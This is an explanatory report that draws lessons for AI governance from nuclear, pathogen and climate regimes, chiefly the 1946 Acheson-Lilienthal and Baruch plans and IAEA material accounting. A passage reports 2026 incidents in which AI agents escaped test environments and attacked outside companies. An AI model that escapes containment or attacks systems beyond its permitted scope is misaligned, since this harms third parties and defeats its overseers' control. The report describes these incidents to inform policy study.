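# What the governance of nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate pollution teaches about governing dangerous AI

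## The three regimes and how they are compared with AI

Since 1945 governments have made rules against three technological dangers that cross borders. The oldest rules cover nuclear weapons. Others cover pathogens (viruses, bacteria and other organisms that cause disease) and the experiments that alter them. A third set covers industrial gases that thin the ozone layer or warm the climate. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no international regime of comparable reach, and much of the argument over whether it needs one draws on these precedents.

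Controlling nuclear weapons means controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. No state can make a bomb without it, and producing it takes large, costly plants. Much of the same material and equipment is also used to generate electricity, so governments could not simply outlaw it. Instead, they let states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes while inspectors keep account of the material.

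A government or group may cultivate pathogens as weapons, and legitimate researchers may release one by accident or publish a result that others misuse. Most of the dispute over research concerns gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties. The contested experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Controlling pathogens is difficult because they reproduce, and because developing weapons requires much the same staff and equipment as developing vaccines.

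The ozone and climate cases concern the by-products of lawful industry. Chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers put into refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas warms the planet, as do other greenhouse gases. The task is to reduce the amount of these gases, either gradually or through a phase-out, a planned and lasting end to the use of a technology. A limited number of chemical companies made the ozone-depleting gases, whereas nearly every firm and household burns fossil fuel or buys something that depends on it.

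| Field | Institution or agreement | Date | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | Promotes peaceful uses and inspects nuclear material |
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Commits states without nuclear weapons to stay without them |
| Pathogens | Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Bans the development and possession of biological weapons |
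| Pathogens | Asilomar Conference | 1975 | Scientists agree on limits for early genetic engineering |
| Ozone | Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Sets schedules for ending ozone-depleting chemicals |
| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1988 | Assesses the science for governments |
| Climate | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 1992 | Provides the framework for later climate agreements |

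### Why AI enters the comparison

The most capable AI models come from private companies, known as frontier developers, which largely decide for themselves when a model is ready for release. Several of their heads have compared AI with nuclear technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both cited the IAEA as an example for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the most powerful systems to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

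In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, points out that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. He asks why AI, which its own makers call comparably dangerous, should go almost unregulated. His argument depends on the makers' warnings, so it is unlikely to persuade readers who doubt them.

AI is also compared with nuclear weapons because one person can make a dangerous decision in both cases. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier developer can release a model that others may use to cause harm. *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that the two face different restraints: voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers may refuse an unlawful order, while a company head answers to investors. Nuclear-armed states also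 keep their weapons under military guard, whereas AI companies make money by spreading their product as widely as they can.

Events in 2026 strengthened the comparison. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own logs and, as Daalder recounts, found three occasions on which its models had left a test environment and attacked the systems of companies unconnected to the tests. In the months that followed, developers voluntarily held back some work.

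Proposals for AI also borrow from the other regimes. Some researchers want an expert panel modeled on the IPCC. Others have called for a moratorium, a halt declared to be temporary. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes the parallel with earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering experiments. But the nuclear precedent dominates the literature and has attracted the most systematic study and the sharpest criticism.

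### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or nuclear institutions for lessons about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up reference lists. She included works whose main aim was insight into AI risks or governance and which drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation for AI, and works that only proposed extending existing law to particular applications such as AI-enabled weapons. These criteria would have excluded a short polemic that dismissed the comparison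 out of hand, so the sample leans towards writers who had found the comparison worth some effort.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. One group covers the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, and considers what scientists and governments can do while a technology is still immature. Another deals with rivalry between states. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of the nuclear arms race with one of commercial innovation races, and found that spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The many works on international institutions and agreements repeatedly discuss the IAEA, usually with reservations. The newest group concerns domestic safety regulation. Its writers are the most optimistic, and recommend measures such as incident reporting,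 liability rules and a requirement that developers show that a risk stays below a threshold set in advance.

Her central finding is that the nuclear analogy is useful even where copying a nuclear policy would fail. It provides concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into a theory of how states might deter one another from rushing for AI dominance by threatening each other's data centres. It also provides warnings. Ord found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and concluded that an AI developer cannot count on secrecy to hold rivals back while it catches up on safety. Finally, the analogy widens the range of options, because governments once seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, which makes equally ambitious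 schemes for AI harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

This claim is defensible but modest. A radical plan isn't workable just because governments once discussed it, and a concept from deterrence theory can mislead as easily as it can clarify. Hatz herself reports that several authors have a methodological worry: nuclear history is a single case, so we can't observe what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

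A September 2026 critique in *Foreign Affairs* makes a stronger objection. It circulated in Russian through Minval Politika's version and in Romanian through Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. It first challenges the view that nuclear governance has been a success. In 1963 President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. Vermeer counts this slow spread, together with the absence of nuclear war since 1945, among the "unequivocal successes" of nuclear governance.

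The critique gives much of the credit to other causes. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Sweden and Switzerland balked at the cost, Argentina and Brazil changed course after their transitions to democracy, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and all four built it. Nuclear war was also only narrowly avoided during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one or two different decisions could have started it.

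The history is sound. The cases are evidence against the idea that treaties and inspectors were enough, but weaker evidence against the idea that they helped, because nobody can put pressure on a secret programme until someone has discovered it.

The other half of the critique concerns differences between the technologies. Nuclear material is far easier to track than the components of AI. States built the bomb and still hold it, while companies build AI under commercial pressure. Nuclear technology has a limited set of uses, while AI is spreading into almost every sector. The public has also seen no AI disaster on the scale of Hiroshima. Hatz lists nearly the same differences. She and the critique both reject copying past regimes and accept that history can serve as a starting point, so they disagree about how much it can still teach.

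Vermeer, writing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people had already proposed parts of their governance as models for AI, and because they differ considerably from one another. He treats encryption as a warning. From the 1970s American officials tried to stop strong cryptography from spreading abroad, and for some two decades they treated it as a munition that needed an export licence. The knowledge spread anyway, and American software companies probably lost business. The rules also encouraged deliberately weakened products, which left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer infers that controls work best on physical things, and that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends on stopping the distribution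 of software or trained models.

He thinks the right precedent depends on how dangerous AI is and how easy it is to build. If dangerous AI needs scarce hardware that governments can monitor, elements of the nuclear model may fit. If the risks turn out to be small, the looser and largely private governance of the internet would be enough. The hard case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, for which he sees some promise in the norms of genetic engineering and little in the controls on encryption. His study covers only part of this report's subject, because he deliberately leaves biological weapons out of his genetic engineering case and does not discuss climate or ozone. He also wrote in 2024, when he could say that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear ones. He allowed that a stark incident might change public opinion, but according to the *Foreign Affairs* critique,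 the incidents of 2026 were probably not of that kind, because they did no large-scale damage and lie far from most people's experience.

### Five questions for every mechanism

The same few properties recur in these disputes, and they suggest five questions about any mechanism proposed for transfer to AI. What physical thing can inspectors count? Who holds the technology? How visible is a breach? How widely do people accept the danger? How fast does the technology change?

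Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. They can count laboratories, but counting pathogen samples is of little use because a sample can grow overnight. Ozone-depleting chemicals leave factories in known quantities, and statisticians can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel a country burns. For AI, the best candidate for measurement is compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run models. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who otherwise favour this approach, have two reservations. The first is that chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium. The second is that nuclear technology has no real parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone can then copy.

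States hold nuclear weapons, although private utilities run many power reactors. Universities, hospitals, companies and military institutes conduct pathogen research. The polluting industries are mostly private. The few frontier AI developers are also mostly private, but far more people can download and modify the models that some of them publish.

Some breaches are much easier to detect than others. Seismometers on other continents can register a nuclear explosion, but the loss of a small amount of material from a civil plant is noticed only if the plant's accounts don't balance. An outbreak is easy to notice, but its origin may stay unclear, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory from outside. Scientists measure ozone-depleting and greenhouse gases directly in the air, so they eventually detect a large violation, even if tracing it to its source takes more work. A large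 AI training run uses a great deal of electricity, which observers can look for. But a finished model may misbehave without even its maker noticing. According to Daalder, Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced almost everyone that nuclear weapons are dangerous. Governments broadly agree that biological weapons are abhorrent, but scientists still disagree about which experiments are too risky to run. Agreement about the threat to the ozone layer came fairly quickly. Climate scientists agree on the basic facts, and the political fight is largely about who should bear the cost. There is least agreement about AI, because specialists differ on whether catastrophe is realistic, and some of those who say it is are building the systems.

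Reactors and power stations run for decades, so the rules for them can go a long time without revision. Biology changes faster. Researchers had the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 by 2013, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos, in breach of his country's regulations. AI developers release markedly stronger models within months, and Hatz suspects that the best historical analogy for AI may change faster than scholars can publish on it.

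AI therefore matches no single precedent. It depends on a scarce physical input, as nuclear weapons do, and is easy to copy, as pathogens are, while its ownership looks most like that of the polluting industries.

### Regulatory capacity and the knowledge behind it

Even a well-chosen rule needs a competent regulator. Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to set workable rules, detect breaches and judge the evidence that regulated parties provide. Much of this capacity is built nationally. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that, for AI as for nuclear weapons, domestic governance is harder and more urgent than international frameworks and should come first.

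One objection to halting AI development is that a society that steps back from a technology will lose this capacity. The objection is hard to assess because a regulator has three tasks after a halt, and it might keep the ability to do one while losing the ability to do another. It must supervise what still exists, such as the spent fuel left after a country closes its reactors, or the models still in use after a pause in training. It must detect hidden work by anyone who ignores the halt. And if the halt ends, it must license a restart, which means judging a developer's safety case for systems that may be more capable than any it has supervised.

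How much it loses depends on the kind of knowledge each task requires. Explicit knowledge can be written down in documents, drawings or code, and is hard to take back once it has spread. Vermeer observes that every failure to protect nuclear secrets was irreversible, and that determined researchers could reach the same results without stealing anything. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. It may fade when practice stops, which could slow a developer who wanted to resume in secret but also make inspectors less able to detect the work.

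## International ownership: the plans of 1946

In January 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and the United Nations was about to discuss how to control it. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power corporation. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After about seven weeks of almost full-time work, the consultants proposed in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that an international body should own and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. Their plan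 is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but gave up on it as the main safeguard. One reason was that atomic power and bombs share so many steps that inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions at every stage from the mine onwards. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium for reactors or bombs, would need 300 inspectors. These foreign inspectors would question people of every rank, see industrial secrets and track where scientists worked.

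Rivalry was the deeper problem. As long as nations ran such plants themselves, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

The consultants therefore proposed changing what counted as a breach. If only an international body could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation whatever its owner intended to do with the ore, so inspectors would no longer have to prove misuse.

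### What the authority would own

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of three problems, or could do so after subtle alterations. The problems were obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making a weapon from it. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would have a monopoly on dangerous activities, while nations and their citizens could carry out all others.

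| Activity | Who would do it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Authority | It owns or leases the deposits and owns the stockpiles |
| Enriching uranium | Authority | It spreads its plants among countries |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Authority | It also disposes of the power that the reactors generate |
| Research on atomic explosives | Authority | It may take this up last |
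| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and private bodies | No limits on grounds of safety |
| Running small research reactors | Nations and private bodies | The Authority approves the design and leases the fuel |
| Running power reactors that make no new fissile material | Nations and private bodies | The Authority reviews the design, leases the fuel and visits often |

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* deliberately kept the Authority's monopoly narrow. Its chapter on safe and dangerous activities, reproduced by Atomic Archive, warned that a total monopoly would be hard to live under and could make the whole scheme lose support. The report still predicted that the Authority's own plants would generate about half of all atomic power.

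The Authority would have no army capable of defending its plants. The plan relied instead on spreading plants and stockpiles across countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would still have similar ones on theirs.

The licensed activities depended heavily on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope so that it still works as fuel but is hard to use in a bomb. Within two weeks of publication, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and one other consultant, wrote that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety, correcting newspaper readers who had taken it for a complete safeguard. In their statement, printed in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that a country would probably need one to three years to build and use the plants that reverse denaturing, but perhaps only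 months if it already had them. The plan could survive this correction because the consultants had always said that the line between safe and dangerous would move, but it needed competent people to keep redrawing that line.

### Why the regulator had to be a developer

This need for competence led to the most original part of the report. Its argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

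1. The techniques for producing fissile material will keep changing.
2. Inspectors cannot recognise an operation whose principles they do not understand.
3. Only an organisation that does research and development itself can keep its understanding up to date.
4. Able scientists and engineers will not take jobs that consist only of policing other people.
5. Therefore the control authority must do research and development itself.

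The consultants were right that engineering methods would change. They noted that the enrichment plants of 1946 were enormous and used vast amounts of power, and that no law of nature required this. Gas centrifuges later did the same job in far smaller plants with far less power. Yet elsewhere in the report the consultants argued that the basic science was settled enough to support a control system for a decade or two, because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which is still true.

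Inspectors also clearly need to understand what they see. The Spectator (1946) made the same point that June, observing that inspectors "would not always know what to look for". But the consultants' scheme reduces this need, because it makes every uranium mine outside the Authority's control illegal, so an inspector only has to recognise a mine. Expertise matters more when the Authority reviews a reactor design or decides whether a new process should be classed as dangerous.

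The claim that only developers can keep up is the weakest. A regulator can hire people who have done the work, require operators to disclose their methods, or exchange staff with laboratories. The consultants counted on such exchanges. They replied that an operator who means to cheat will hide the discovery that makes cheating possible. Disclosure rules are little use against such an operator. An authority with its own laboratories might make the same discovery, but only if it kept pace with the best national scientists. The plan could not guarantee that, because it left most fields of research open to those scientists.

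The consultants supported their premise about recruitment with comparisons rather than evidence. They thought a pure inspectorate would attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, while a growing field would attract the sort who had gone to work for the airlines. This is plausible for 1946, when nuclear physics was new and glamorous. But people who join an organisation to build up a field may be slow to conclude that part of it should stop, and the Authority would be both operator and judge. The consultants hardly considered this drawback. They saw combining the two roles as an advantage, because designers could make plants easy to audit from the start. They left outside supervision to a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, which would oversee the Authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies.

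Even if all four premises are true, the argument supports only the need for a regulator with a serious research arm, not the claim that the regulator must own the mines and reactors. That claim rests on the separate points about rivalry and easily recognised breaches.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report that others had written, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the House of Representatives. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on as his advisers, partly so that they could criticise him if they disagreed.

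*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and its monopoly. It also kept the argument about expertise, and said that the Authority must lead the world in atomic knowledge.

Baruch's main addition was punishment. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb illegally to wilfully obstructing the Authority, and asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He wanted no veto because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had relied on early warning, which would let other nations respond alone or together. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that in private many called the veto clause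 "unrealistic". The clause would probably have added little, since punishing a great power would have meant something close to war, with or without a vote.

Baruch also insisted that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The consultants had left the timetable to negotiation, although Acheson pointed out in his covering letter that their plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

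### The Soviet answer and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months. A system of supervision would follow. He left its form vague, assigned the punishment of violators to national laws, and rejected any change to the veto. In July he declared the American proposals unacceptable as a whole and in their separate parts.

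The technical work went better, and in the autumn a scientific committee of the commission found no basis for supposing that effective control was technologically impossible. On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch then resigned. The commission produced two more reports and admitted a stalemate in the last, in May 1948. The General Assembly suspended the work in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own nuclear device. Governments eventually created the much weaker IAEA in 1957, which applies safeguards to plants that others own.

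### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin was determined to get the bomb and no offer would have stopped him. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Another explanation puts more weight on the American lead. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States still held bombs. The consultants had assured American readers that their country would be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed at any stage, and Soviet officials could read that assurance too. Wu faults American policymakers for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet side needed.

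Domestic politics made it difficult to offer better terms. Baruch had to pledge in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without Congress's consent before the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee would promise to confirm him without a hearing. In July 1946, a few weeks into the talks, Congress banned exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until it was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The army had also discharged nearly seven million people by April, which made the bomb more valuable to those who remained.

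Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examined the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. They consider secrecy important and perhaps harmful. The scientific committee, for example, relied mostly on what the Americans had published. The Soviet representative called this information "limited and incomplete", and treated the committee's favourable finding as only hypothetical. The consultants had foreseen this problem and had written that delegates must know enough to be sure that nobody was withholding anything relevant.

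Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that support for radical control can be "tenuous and cynical", and that policymaking in such cases may look more like muddling through than grand strategy. Baruch's appointment fits that description, since it owed more to the Senate than to any theory of control. Soviet aims alone were probably enough to defeat the plan. But the Americans never offered to give up anything important first, so the talks did not really test those aims.

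### A joint laboratory or a monopoly for AI

Several writers have revived the idea for AI. The milder version, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics centre, is a joint laboratory that need not have a monopoly. A stricter version would give one international body the sole right to develop the most dangerous systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites works on such projects, including one on international governance by Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) describes a related proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues for an international organisation to oversee a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute.

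A compute threshold could serve the purpose that uranium served in the 1946 plans. If only the joint project may train models above the threshold, any other training run of that size is a breach, and inspectors don't need to ask what the model is for. But the threshold lacks the firm physical basis the consultants had. Developers find ways to train better models on the same chips, so a fixed limit protects less every year and someone has to keep lowering it.

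That strengthens the case for a regulator with first-hand knowledge of frontier training. But the 1946 argument also implies that the regulator would have to build frontier systems itself to stay at least as well informed as any evader, and so would create some of the danger it was meant to prevent. The consultants accepted this risk for bombs and assigned research on explosives to the Authority. The risk is harder to contain for AI, because a thief could copy a finished model far more easily than build a bomb from a stolen design.

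Ownership is a further obstacle. In 1946 the American government could offer its own plants to an international body, but today's AI laboratories belong to companies. An AI authority would have to buy out the companies, expropriate them or bring them in as partners. Partnership would be difficult inside the United Nations system because, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), its organisations are often ill-suited to direct private participation and often vehemently opposed to it.

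*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also warns that, in the worst case, centralised control could help an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise the technology. It finds no widespread agreement on how such an organisation should be governed.

The objection closest to the Soviet one is that a joint project would lock in one country's lead. It would presumably start from the models, chips and staff of whichever country was ahead. The other members would give up their own programmes and depend on the joint one. If it broke up, the host would keep most of the hardware and experienced people. Some proposals explicitly put one country in the lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses four institutions, one of which is a partnership of allied governments and companies led by the United States. A rival outside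 the alliance could reasonably see that as a way to win the race rather than end it.

The consultants replied in 1946 that the American lead would not last anyway. They expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, with or without a treaty. This argument is less reassuring for AI, because the leading country may pull further ahead if AI systems speed up AI research.

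Their other remedy, spreading the facilities among countries, applies better to AI. Members could host data centres and hold copies of the models, so that no single host could shut the others out. But any member could then leave with a copy. Baruch counted on perhaps 12 months between a country seizing a plant and having a bomb, while a government that took a working model could start using it almost at once.

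A more promising reply is that countries could build trust by raising their investments in a joint laboratory step by step, each in response to the others, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests. That would suit a laboratory that members fund while continuing their own programmes. It does less for a monopoly, because the leading country must at some point stop its own work before it can be sure that its rivals have stopped theirs. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

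## Inspection and material accounting

The consultants of 1946 doubted that foreign inspectors could monitor nuclear plants that nations ran themselves. The IAEA has tried to do roughly that for more than sixty years. Its safeguards use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

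### From the declaration to the Board

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for members of the treaty, a state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, ore mills and certain waste sites. It also supplies the design of each plant, and inspectors visit to check that the builders followed it. The operator then keeps accounts of the material, which the state passes to the IAEA.

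Usually once a year the operator measures everything in the plant and closes the books with a sum called the material balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg left. If the operator finds 88 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the difference should be zero for material in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and anything else indicates a problem. For powder or liquid, some difference is normal, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the equipment. The operator can even measure more material than expected.

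Seals and cameras monitor the material between measurements. If last year's seal on a container is intact, an inspector can rely on last year's figure for its contents. As long as seals, cameras and visits leave no gap, the agency has an unbroken record of where the material is, known as continuity of knowledge.

Inspectors also check the operator's figures for themselves. How closely and how often they do so depends on the material's significant quantity and timeliness goal. The significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a bomb. The timeliness goal is the time within which the agency wants to detect a loss of that size. It roughly matches the conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into bomb components. The conversion times below come from the glossary, and the goals from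 its 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to three weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | The same | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to twelve months | One year |

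Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. Baker reports that critics think the quantities are too high, and that the intervals are outdated because modern plants enrich uranium faster.

Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they check many containers quickly and roughly to detect whether a few have been emptied, and measure a random sample precisely to detect whether a little has been taken from many. If 25 of a plant's 500 containers are missing material, measuring 45 chosen at random gives roughly a 90% chance of including at least one of the 25. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95%. Inspectors make some visits at random times, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, so that a state cannot plan around a fixed schedule.

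IAEA analysts then compare the results with the state's reports. They treat a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more, a broken seal, or a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly. The agency first asks the state to explain. It may then repeat measurements or request a special inspection, which goes beyond its normal access.

Serious cases go to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds that a case has merit, it informs all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and they decide how to respond. The treaty itself sets no penalties. An IAEA booklet on safeguards adds that the Board's duty to report also applies when inspectors were unable to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Under the rules, then, a state can't avoid a report by withholding information from inspectors. In practice, Baker finds, the agency seems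 to reserve such reports for fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

### How large a loss the accounts can reveal

This system works well for fuel assemblies but much less well for reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and extract the plutonium. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected uncertainty of about 1% in such a plant's material balance. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is an uncertainty of about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

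The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal is larger still:

1. The 80 kg is a standard deviation. Even if nothing is missing, the balance will vary around zero by about that much from year to year.
2. To keep false alarms to 5%, the agency must ignore any result below 1.645 standard deviations, which is about 132 kg.
3. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of it as to exaggerate it.
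4. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss must lie another 1.645 standard deviations higher. That makes 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg.

This is enough plutonium for about 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. If only 8 kg were missing, the alarm would sound about 6% of the time, barely more often than if none were missing.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, takes the general formula from the IAEA's past practice. The threshold is 3.29 times the relative error times the amount handled between inventories. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this formula to calculate a threshold of 246 kg for the large reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. By then the IAEA had accepted that it could not meet its target at such plants and had adopted a looser one, based on what instruments could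 detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, object that the agency lowered the standard to suit the safeguards when it should have improved the safeguards to meet the standard. The IAEA has since dropped the looser target too, but the expected error for reprocessing was still 1% in 2001.

Accepting more false alarms would make smaller losses detectable. But each alarm can interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who hear too many may ignore them or switch the system off.

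Discrepancies have taken years to resolve. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unaccounted material had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator attributed it to powder stuck inside the equipment, but could not measure the powder well enough for the IAEA to rule out a diversion. The agency wanted the equipment cut open, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning and replacing the equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the unaccounted material to less than 10 kg.

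In 2005 staff at the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain discovered that solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium had been leaking for about eight months. The plant's material accountants noticed the leak before the safety staff did. Lyman argues that a thief could also have gone undetected for months or years, though he does not suggest that anyone stole material in either case.

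Closing the balance more often makes smaller losses detectable. If the Rokkasho-sized plant in the example did so every week, it would handle about 154 kg between inventories, and with the same 1% error the detectable loss would be about 5 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators and inspectors use near-real-time accounting, in which instruments estimate the material inside the equipment while it runs. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014) describes how the method was introduced at the main plutonium plants of a Japanese site from 1999 onwards, because ordinary accounting could not give high confidence in timely detection. The method is less accurate than a full inventory, and a thief who takes very little each week is still hard to catch.

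Other measures fill more of the gap. Sensors track the solutions in the tanks, seals show whether someone has opened a tank, and cameras watch the pools where spent fuel arrives. Inspectors verify the plant's design so that they know where material could leave. A reprocessing plant has far too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover them all, so the assurance comes from the overlap between measures. Nobody can express that assurance as a single probability, as they can with the material balance.

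Inspectors also need to know how a plant works. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American research centre, describes a 1987 plan to improve safeguards at the Tokai reprocessing plant (PNNL, 2010). According to the plan, the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough. Los Alamos developed some of the instruments for measuring plutonium there, but knowledge of a plant has to come largely from its owners, who may not want to share it. In 2004 Brazil hid equipment at its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect commercial secrets, and inspectors gained access only after negotiations.

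### Programmes outside the accounts

Even perfect accounts don't cover a plant that the state has not declared. Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After Iraq was defeated in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. One of Iraq's methods was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and American engineers had later abandoned. Because its inspectors were used to auditing declared material, the IAEA borrowed specialists in enrichment and weapons from member states.

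In the first inspections in North Korea, in 1992, inspectors checked the government's declaration that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Plutonium's composition changes as it ages, so laboratories could use the inspectors' samples to estimate when it was separated. The results indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs then showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in 1993 the Board reported the case to the Security Council.

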